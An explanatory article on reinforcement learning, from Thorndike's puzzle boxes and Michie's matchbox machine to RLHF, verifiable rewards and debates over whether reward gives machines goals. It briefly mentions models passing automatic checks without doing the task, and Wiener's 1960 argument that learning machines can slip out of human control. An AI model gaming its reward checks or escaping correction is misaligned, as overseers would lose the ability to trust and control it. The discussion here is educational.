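# Reinforcement learning: its origins, its growth and its place in debates about AI agency

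## What is reinforcement learning, and how did it begin?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number that reflects how good the outcome was, and becomes more or less likely to take the same action again. Nobody tells it which action was right. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play the board game Go and, more recently, to train large language models. The idea comes from animal psychology, and researchers were building it into machines in the early 1950s.

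The term "reinforcement learning" has three slightly different meanings across fields, according to the cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS. Psychologists use it for how animals, including people, learn to make choices that bring rewards and avoid punishments. Neuroscientists use it for a particular brain network that carries information about reward. In artificial intelligence, it means a class of learning problems and the algorithms that solve them, and much of the vocabulary comes from psychology.

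### The basic concepts in one game

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show all the parts of reinforcement learning. Suppose a program plays noughts and moves first. The program is the *agent*, the learner that chooses actions. The *environment* is everything that responds to its choices, which here means the board, the rules and the opponent. At each turn the agent faces a position and picks an empty square. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. A beginner's policy might give all nine squares the same probability on the first move.

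In one game, Nought opens in the top left corner, and Cross replies in the middle of the top row. Nought takes the center, which threatens a diagonal, so Cross has to block in the bottom right corner. Nought then plays bottom left, threatening both the left column and the other diagonal. Cross can block only one of them, and Nought wins with its fourth move.

The *reward* is a number that measures how good the outcome was, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a defeat, with 0 after every move that does not end the game. The agent's objective is a large *return*, the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually given less weight. OECS writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a win in four moves is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, as seen from the opening move, while a win in three is worth 0.81, so discounting favors the quicker win.

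The only nonzero reward arrives after the fourth move. That move completed the line, but almost any player would have found it once the third move had created the double threat. Cross had arguably lost the game much earlier, since the center is the only safe reply to a corner opening. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later outcome, and a single reward at the end of the game helps very little with this.

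### Learning from evaluation and learning from correct answers

A teacher could instead train the same program by listing positions, labeling each with the best move, and adjusting the program whenever its move differed from the label. This is *supervised learning*. People often confuse it with reinforcement learning, partly because both seem to involve learning from errors.

Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains how rewards differ from the errors used in supervised learning. Andrew Barto helped to revive reinforcement learning around 1980, and confusion between the two was one of the first things he and his colleagues had to clear up. In supervised learning, an error is the difference between what the system did and what it should have done, so computing it requires knowing the right answer. A reward is an evaluation, and it may come from a critic who doesn't know what the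 right action would have been. Barto compares this with a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing how to improve it. The critic could even rate a film without seeing it, by watching its effect on an audience. Similarly, a score of −1 after a lost game of noughts and crosses does not identify the bad move or the move that should have replaced it.

The agent therefore has to try things. Barto calls reinforcement learning "selectional", like evolution by natural selection, because it generates alternatives and keeps the ones that turn out well, whereas a supervised learning system gets the correct answers from labels. The trials need not be random, but their outcomes must be at least partly unknown beforehand, or there would be nothing to discover. Reinforcement learning also differs from plain search because the agent remembers what worked in which situation, so with enough experience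 it may no longer need to search.

A reinforcement learning agent may never find a better move if it always repeats its best one so far, but it gives up reward if it keeps experimenting. OECS illustrates this dilemma with a diner who may have to eat several bad meals before finding a restaurant better than the convenient one next door. Supervised learners do not face this choice, because their labels do not depend on what they try.

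### From puzzle boxes to the first simulations

The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied this kind of learning half a century before computers existed to run it. He distrusted the evidence of his day about animal minds, which consisted largely of stories about clever pets. He complained that nobody notices the hundreds of times dogs get lost, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes an anecdote. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) instead presented experiments that he had first published in 1898.

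Thorndike put hungry cats and dogs into boxes they could escape by some simple act, and left food outside in sight. A typical cat box was about 20 inches long and 12 high. In one of them, a wire loop hung six inches above the floor, and a string ran from it over a pulley to the bolt on the door. If the cat clawed or bit the loop, or rubbed against it in the right way, the bolt came loose and a weight pulled the door open. Another box required three acts. Thorndike timed each escape and repeated the trial until the time was short and nearly constant. If an animal failed for long enough, he took it out unfed. At first the cats clawed at everything and made the successful movement by accident. Over repeated trials the useless movements disappeared, and escape times could fall from 300 seconds to six or seven.

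In 1911 Thorndike stated the general principle as the law of effect. In the version Barto quotes, a response accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction becomes "more firmly connected with the situation", and is therefore more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and a stronger feeling of either kind produces a larger change. In the terms above, the connections are a policy and the satisfaction is a reward. Psychologists have since modified the law, partly because reward and punishment do not have equal and opposite effects. The law also applies most naturally when satisfaction comes at once, as it does when a door falls open. It is harder to apply when satisfaction is delayed, as when a chess player wins forty moves after a good decision.

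Alan Turing applied the idea to machines. His 1948 report describes what he called a pleasure-pain system, in a passage Barto also quotes. When the machine reaches a configuration for which it has no prescribed action, it chooses one at random and records the choice as tentative. A pain stimulus cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus makes them all permanent. This is a complete scheme for learning by trial and error, but a crude one, because each stimulus cancels or keeps every choice made since the previous stimulus, whether good or bad.

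Turing did little more with the design. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described an electromechanical mouse named Theseus that found its way through a maze by a kind of trial and error. The first simulation on a digital computer came in 1954, when Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark ran a small neural network that learned from reward. In the same year Marvin Minsky, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described an analog network of this type in his doctoral dissertation at Princeton. (It was Minsky who, in 1961, gave the credit assignment problem its name.)

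These beginnings led to little. Farley and Clark's next paper was on pattern recognition, for which labeled examples work well, and others moved in the same direction. In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described their error-correcting method as "trial and error", although it depended on being given the desired output. Barto concludes that many researchers believed they were studying trial-and-error learning when they were studying supervised learning. Two projects from these years did study trial-and-error learning, one with matchboxes and one on an IBM mainframe.

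### Michie's matchboxes

Donald Michie was a British computer scientist who had worked on breaking the German Tunny code during the Second World War. In 1963 he described a machine called MENACE, short for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. MENACE moved first and had one matchbox for every position it could face, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Michie's paper gives 287 positions, while popular accounts such as Chalkdust's *Menace* give 304 boxes.

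Each box contained colored beads, with one color for each distinct move. To choose a move, the operator took the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forward. A V-shaped partition caught the first bead to arrive, and its color determined the move. A color's share of the beads in a box was the probability of that move, so the contents of the boxes were a policy in physical form. After a win, the operator added three beads of the chosen color to each box MENACE had used. After a draw, the operator added one, because a draw is a good result against a competent opponent. After a loss, the operator removed the chosen bead from each box.

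Michie also had to deal with credit assignment. He reasoned, from observations of animals and from common sense, that more recent choices probably bear more responsibility for the outcome. He therefore started the boxes for the machine's first move with four beads of each color, and those for its second, third and fourth moves with three, two and one. With fewer beads in the later boxes, the same bonus or forfeit had a much larger effect late in the game than early.

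In the opening box, for example, symmetry reduces the nine squares to three kinds of move (corner, side and center), so the box starts with twelve beads in three colors. The table compares this box with a last-stage box that offers three distinct moves.

| Result of the game | Probability of repeating the move, opening box | Probability of repeating the move, last-stage box |
|---|---|---|
| Before any game | 4/12 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
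| After a win (three beads added) | 7/15, about 0.47 | 4/6, about 0.67 |
| After a draw (one bead added) | 5/13, about 0.38 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| After a defeat (one bead removed) | 3/11, about 0.27 | 0 |

A single defeat thus removes a last-stage move. The removal is permanent because the operator adds only beads of the color that came out, and a missing color cannot come out. This is right if the move handed the opponent a win, but if the real mistake came earlier, the machine has lost a move that may have been harmless.

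Michie himself played the first tournament against the machine, 220 games over two days. He won easily at first, but the machine was soon opening only in the corner, and after about twenty games it was drawing consistently. He then tried unsound replies to trap it, which worked until the machine adjusted to those too, and he withdrew after losing eight games out of ten. This was one run against one opponent who kept changing his play, so it is better evidence that the machine learned than of how fast such machines learn in general.

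A simulation on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second, allowed more systematic trials. When both sides moved at random, the opening player had an advantage of about two to one. When the opening player learned against a random opponent, neither of two runs reached infallible play. Michie thought the reinforcements were almost certainly too strong, so that the program formed conclusions too early and never entirely got rid of them. He also pointed out that a random opponent is much harder to learn from than an expert, because an expert keeps the game within a small part of the possible positions. When both sides learned, both played at a near-expert level after a few hundred games.

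The simulation also changed the reinforcement rule. The program multiplied the odds of a move after a win and divided them after a defeat, so a bad move became rare but never disappeared. The factor was larger for moves closer to the end of the game. For example, a move with a probability of 2/5 has odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying these by a factor of 2 gives odds of 4 to 3, which is a probability of 4/7.

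In a later version, Michie measured each result against a running average of past results instead of giving each outcome a fixed value. A draw then rewarded a program that usually lost and punished one that usually won. The difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected is now a standard quantity in the field, called reward prediction error.

### Samuel's checkers program

A box for every position is practical only in a very small game. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on checkers from the early 1950s, completed his first learning program in 1955 and demonstrated it on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that exploring the whole game would involve some 10⁴⁰ choices of move, far more than any conceivable machine could handle. His program therefore had to evaluate positions it had not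 encountered before.

It did so by looking ahead and scoring positions with a formula. From the current position, the program worked through possible continuations, normally at least three moves deep and up to twenty when captures were pending. It scored the position at the end of each line and then worked backward, on the assumption that the machine would always choose the branch with the highest score and the opponent the branch with the lowest. This produced a "backed-up" score for the current position and the best move.

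Samuel called the formula a scoring polynomial. It was a weighted sum of measurable features of the board. One feature was the piece advantage, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Others included the number of squares open to a side's pieces and control of the center. In present-day terms, the polynomial was a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from a situation. Besides the piece advantage, Samuel supplied 38 terms. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. It had to learn which terms mattered, how much, and whether each was good or bad.

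This raised what Samuel called a logical difficulty, because the only available measure of performance was the same polynomial that the program was supposed to improve. His solution relied on a score backed up from several moves ahead being more trustworthy than one computed directly from the current board. The program saved its score for a position and, on its next turn, compared it with the new backed-up score. Samuel called the difference "delta". If the saved score was 3 and the backed-up score is 8, delta is 5. The earlier judgment was too pessimistic, so the terms that had counted in the position's favor deserve more weight. A negative delta leads to the opposite correction. Over many moves, the program tracked how well the sign of each term agreed with the sign of delta and set the weights accordingly. It recorded marks against the term with the poorest record and eventually moved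 that term to the back of the reserve list. Temporal-difference learning, which refined this method in the 1980s, is based on the same comparison of an earlier prediction with a later one.

The program practiced by playing against itself in two versions, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its polynomial after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's polynomial. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel wanted a drastic change because learning could get stuck on a mediocre set of weights that no small adjustment would improve.

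In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely poorly at first. By games 15 to 21, fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and towards the end people described it as a better-than-average player. But its learning was erratic, and it lost five of the last seven games. Samuel identified several faults, including a failure of credit assignment in which the program credited positions that allowed a spectacular move rather than the quieter positions that had prepared it. He lengthened the span over which the program computed delta, slowed the introduction of new terms, and made some other repairs. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable, in part because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's polynomial during some of the tests. After 28 games,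 the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel had also tried a simpler method, rote learning, in which the program stored positions with their backed-up scores. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played very good openings but a poor middle game. The program needed what Samuel called a sense of direction, because in a won position its scores did not favor a faster win over a slower one. He fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move of delay, which has the same effect as the discount factor in the return.

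Neither version rewarded the learning process for winning as such. A polynomial can agree perfectly with its own later scores while measuring nothing of interest, and Samuel gave the example of a program that simply counted the squares on the board. His safeguard was a piece-advantage term that the program could not alter, though the weights of the other terms were free to change. Piece advantage is closely correlated with winning at checkers, so it was a sensible stand-in, but Samuel, not the program, chose it and decided that having more pieces was good. He noted that with the sign of this term reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and that learning could then only make it better at doing so. He described the term as in effect one of the instructions "defining its task". The learning procedure improved play towards whatever end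 the programmer had fixed, and it could not detect a wrong sign. By 1960 the program had become an example in a dispute about whether machines can have aims of their own.

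## How did it become a theory, and then a way to train the largest AI models?

Samuel's checkers program had few successors in the 1960s and 1970s. Most AI researchers turned to symbolic reasoning and regarded trial and error as a "weak method", one that makes little use of knowledge about the problem. One exception was BOXES, a 1968 program by Michie and Roger Chambers that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart.

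The revival began with a hypothesis about the brain. In 1972 Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, proposed that individual neurons are hedonists, each adjusting its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain. He thought that researchers who studied only supervised learning had lost sight of something essential, the drive to obtain a result from the environment. In the late 1970s Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, to find out whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing, and Richard Sutton soon joined as a graduate student. Barto recalls that they concluded the ideas were worth pursuing. Klopf's claim about single neurons remains unsettled, but the research it prompted did not depend on its being true.

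### Bellman's equation

Much of the theory already existed in another field. In the 1950s the applied mathematician Richard Bellman worked on optimal control, the problem of steering a system over time to maximize or minimize some measure of its behavior. In 1957 he introduced the *Markov decision process*, which is now the standard way to describe a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the states that may follow, and the rewards. Its defining assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A position in noughts and crosses satisfies this assumption, but a single video frame of a moving ball doesn't, because it doesn't show which way the ball is going.

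Bellman expressed the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the largest expected return obtainable from state s, r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The value of a state is the expected reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. An agent that knew the correct values would only need to look one step ahead to choose the best action.

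Bellman's method for solving such equations, dynamic programming, works backward from the end or sweeps repeatedly through all the states. It requires knowing every transition probability. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Samuel's program performed a version of the same operation when it backed up scores during play, but Barto found no reference by either man to the other's work.

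### Learning from the next prediction

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson returned to the task used to test BOXES, balancing a pole hinged to a cart on a short track. The only signal was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track. In their program, an *actor* chose the pushes and a *critic* learned to predict the penalty to come. Changes in the critic's predictions gave the actor immediate feedback on each push, so it could learn before the pole fell.

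The evaluation is the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the critic predicts −0.2 when the pole is nearly upright and −0.6 after a push leaves it leaning. There is no penalty yet, so r is 0, and with a discount factor γ of 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − (−0.2), or −0.34. The actor makes that push less likely, and the critic lowers its prediction for the earlier position.

In a 1988 paper, Sutton separated the critic's method from the choice of actions and presented it as a general way to learn predictions. The method, *temporal-difference learning*, improves a prediction by moving it toward a later one. Sutton gave the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster can correct the judgment behind Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday. Sutton also proved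 that the method converges under certain conditions.

Chris Watkins combined this with Bellman's framework in 1989. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action in each state directly from experience, without a model of the environment. After each step it applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

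A corridor has two squares, A and B. Going forward from A leads to B and earns nothing, while going forward from B leads out of the corridor and earns a reward of 1. Both estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Passes completed | Value of going forward from A | Value of going forward from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
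| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first pass, the step from A leads to a square with a value of 0, so the estimate for A doesn't change. The step from B earns a reward of 1, so the estimate for B moves halfway there, to 0.5. On the second pass, the target for A is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, and its estimate moves halfway there, to 0.225. Credit for the reward has moved back one square, although the program kept no record of its route. With more passes, the estimates approach 0.9 for A and 1 for B, the values that satisfy Bellman's equation.

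The rule uses the best next action rather than the one the agent takes, so the agent can experiment and still learn the values of the best policy. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto date the full union of dynamic programming and learning to Watkins's work.

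The theory also turned out to match activity in the brain. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory found that dopamine neurons fire in a burst after a reward only if the animal does not expect it, and that as the animal learns, the burst shifts to the earlier cue that predicts the reward. Temporal-difference errors behave the same way, and neuroscientists now almost universally accept that these bursts carry reward prediction errors.

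### From tables to neural networks

Q-learning in this form needs a table with an entry for every action in every state, so it can't handle large problems. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. Barto estimated that one sweep through them with conventional dynamic programming would have taken the fastest computers of the early 1990s more than 1,000 years. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon (1992) replaced the table with a neural network, which could estimate the value of positions absent from its training from similar ones. The program trained the network by temporal-difference learning on games against itself. It needed more than a million games to play near the level of the world's best players. Training was feasible because it covered only positions that arose in play.

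Barto's student Robert Crites applied the same approach to a simulation of four elevators in a ten-floor building. The system had over 10²² states. After 60,000 simulated hours, the learned policy outperformed the best control rules the group knew of.

Combining Q-learning with larger networks was harder. Successive moments of experience are very similar, so a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned before. The target in the Q-learning rule also depends on the network's estimates, so it shifts whenever the network changes. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind dealt with both problems in DQN, the deep Q-network, which made *deep reinforcement learning* widely known. The 2013 version learned seven Atari video games from raw pixels, using the last four frames so that motion was visible. It stored past experience and trained on random samples of it, a method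 called *experience replay*. The 2015 version added a *target network*, a copy of the network that was kept fixed for thousands of steps at a time and used to compute the targets.

The 2015 version learned 49 games separately, with the same design and settings for each. It beat earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of them and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. Mnih and colleagues also tested the system without each of the two additions and without both. On the game Breakout, the full system averaged about 317 points. The average fell to 241 without the target network, to 10 without replay, and to 3 without either. The full system scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, because the first reward comes only after a long and exact sequence of moves that random play almost never produces.

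DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone, whereas the original AlphaGo had begun by imitating expert games. Its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win, and a search used both to look ahead. Training then moved the probabilities toward the moves that the search preferred, and the estimate toward the actual winner. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so learning from it improved the network, which in turn improved the search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is a favorable case, though, because its rules provide a perfect simulator and an indisputable reward.

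### Rewards for language

A language model already has a policy before any reinforcement learning. *Pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, leaves it with a probability for every possible next token. Reinforcement learning treats each token, or the whole answer, as an action, and usually adjusts these probabilities with a *policy gradient*, a method that Ronald Williams set out in 1992:

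change in θ ∝ (reward − expected reward) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. Training moves the parameters in that direction if the action led to more reward than expected, and in the opposite direction if it led to less.

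No formula measures whether an answer is helpful, so the first difficulty was finding a reward. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* uses a model of people's preferences to supply the reward. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to give the preferred clips higher total reward, then trained the agent using the rewards it predicted. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

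Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-3 in 2022 to make InstructGPT. They followed three steps that Lambert (2026) calls canonical in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. They first trained the model to imitate answers written by people, then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much more useful, but it didn't necessarily know more.

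For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the reward model. With *verifiable rewards*, an answer typically earns 1 if the final result is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. These checks are inexpensive and need no human labels, but a model can sometimes pass one without doing the task.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a pretrained model that it had trained further by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and a required format. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and the group's average reward served as the expected reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above expectation and each wrong one 0.25 below, before some rescaling. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy on a single attempt rose from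 15.6% to 71.0%, and taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to help prepare the training of R1, which alternated supervised learning with reinforcement learning and reached 79.8% on a single attempt.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

A higher score on a single attempt can mean that a model now solves problems it could not solve before, or that it now reliably finds solutions it used to find occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, distinguished the two by allowing many attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For example, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve each of two problems 2% of the time. If training raised the rate to 90% on one and lowered it to zero on the other, the average on a single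 attempt would rise from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both, and the trained model only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

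Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school-level questions. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23. The evidence is weaker for their further claim that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, since part of that evidence comes from only two problems. They also left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

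The policy-gradient rule suggests why the base model might limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, each reward equals the average and the parameters do not change. DQN had the same difficulty with Montezuma's Revenge. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Foster and colleagues showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives good answers some probability. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current methods mostly amplify lines of reasoning established very early in training. Even occasional success may not be enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems that models fail to learn even though some of their answers earn a reward.

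The main reply is that new abilities can be combinations of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which training on simple steps can produce long chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete a chain of thirty steps about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, it will succeed about 4% of the time. No feasible number of attempts would have revealed that solution in the base model, even though it could already do each step some of the time. So part of the dispute is whether reliably combining familiar steps counts as a new ability.

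Evidence from inside a network supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end. This suggests that training did more than strengthen existing patterns. But a feature that was inactive early on might have been available to the model and rarely used.

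Short reinforcement learning runs on small models seem mainly to make existing abilities more reliable. Reinforcement learning could plausibly also produce new abilities by combining existing ones, and the largest models now receive far more of it than the models Yue and colleagues tested.

### How much of frontier training is reinforcement learning?

The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Lambert, estimates that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. These outside estimates cover all the companies' computing, including what they use to serve customers, so they do not show reinforcement learning's share of the training of any one model. The reversal is still striking, because much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 between 2018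 and 2023 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining, according to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

Pretraining has not stalled, however. Its progress is usually measured by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

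Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this second stage of training teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes leading models more capable in practice, but it doesn't show whether the base model could have reached the same answers with enough attempts.

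It is less clear how far the shift should go. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share first rises and then falls.

The tasks have also grown longer. AI companies now train models in simulated workplaces and software systems, and Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year. Lambert's slides include data from one day of a Microsoft training run, in which a typical mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and one turn. A typical software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, with the model choosing what to do at each turn.

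## Does training on reward give a system goals?

A system that chooses 249 steps in a row to finish a piece of software looks as if it has a goal. Samuel's checkers program had already raised the question of whether a machine can have goals. In 1960 it led to an exchange in *Science* between Samuel and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

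### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common assumption that machines must always remain under human control because nothing comes out of them that people have not put in. He gave the counterexample of checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The programmer had chosen the features that the program considered, but had not foreseen its tactics or final weights. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines no longer had fully effective control of them.

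Losing at checkers does no harm, so the danger depended on two further points. First, a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so their criticism may come too late to matter. Second, its objective may differ from what people want. A machine built to fight a nuclear war would have to be trained on a war game, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including national survival. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles it couldn't sell. Wiener advised making sure that the purpose put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

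Samuel replied in September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out nothing that has not gone in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He said its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

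Samuel was right about where his program's behavior came from, since a scoring formula, a learning procedure and a series of games explain all of it. But the disaster in Wiener's war game requires nothing more, because it comes from the machine doing what its scoring rule favors. Samuel had made nearly the same point when he noted that reversing one sign would make his program learn to lose its pieces. Samuel was asking whether a machine has a will of its own, while Wiener was asking whether people can foresee and stop what it does, which they may be unable to do even if it has no will.

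Each argument also has a gap. A plan that a machine learns may derive from its programmer's intentions, in that they caused it, and still be one the programmer would have forbidden. Samuel's final choice also leaves out a third view, that human will is real even though human actions have mechanical causes. Wiener's checkers example shows that a program can surprise and defeat its maker, but Samuel could still switch the program off. In Wiener's argument, the loss of control comes from his assumption that actions in war are fast and irrevocable.

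Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called the later fears "largely unjustified". Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but few learned from reward, so their record was weak evidence about machines that do.

One can ask whether a system has goals without first deciding whether it has a will. A system is *goal-directed* if the best explanation of its behavior is that it selects actions for an outcome that it represents or reliably brings about. This definition does not specify how training on reward is related to that outcome.

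### Which goals can a reward express?

Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. If this is true, an engineer can set any goal by choosing the right reward.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, went further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment could produce intelligence. They distinguished this proposal from the reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals that rewards can express rather than the abilities that come from pursuing reward. In their example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger needs perception to pick out good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and some social skill to keep other squirrels from stealing them. Their main example from AI was AlphaZero, a successor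 of AlphaGo Zero, which developed new openings and a sense of when to play safe although its reward depended only on the game's outcome. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputed that a single-number reward would be enough.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives precise conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. It proves that a reward based only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

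Four of the axioms come from the standard theory of rational choice:

- *Completeness:* the preferences rank any two prospects, if only as equally good.
- *Transitivity:* they do not go in circles.
- *Independence:* mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- *Continuity:* if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

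The fifth axiom, which is new, concerns time. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them but may not reverse it. Together, the axioms allow the value of any history to take the form

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t is a step, h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can differ from step to step.

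Some reasonable goals break these rules. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected risk within an allowance. Route A earns 1 and uses exactly the allowance. Route B earns 3 but exceeds the allowance by 1, so the company prefers A. Route C earns nothing and stays 1 below the allowance. If a coin toss decides between B and C, the average risk is exactly the allowance and the taxi earns 1.5 on average. A coin toss between A and C also stays within the allowance but earns only 0.5 on average, so the company now prefers the option that includes B. This reversal violates independence, and no single reward can express the goal.

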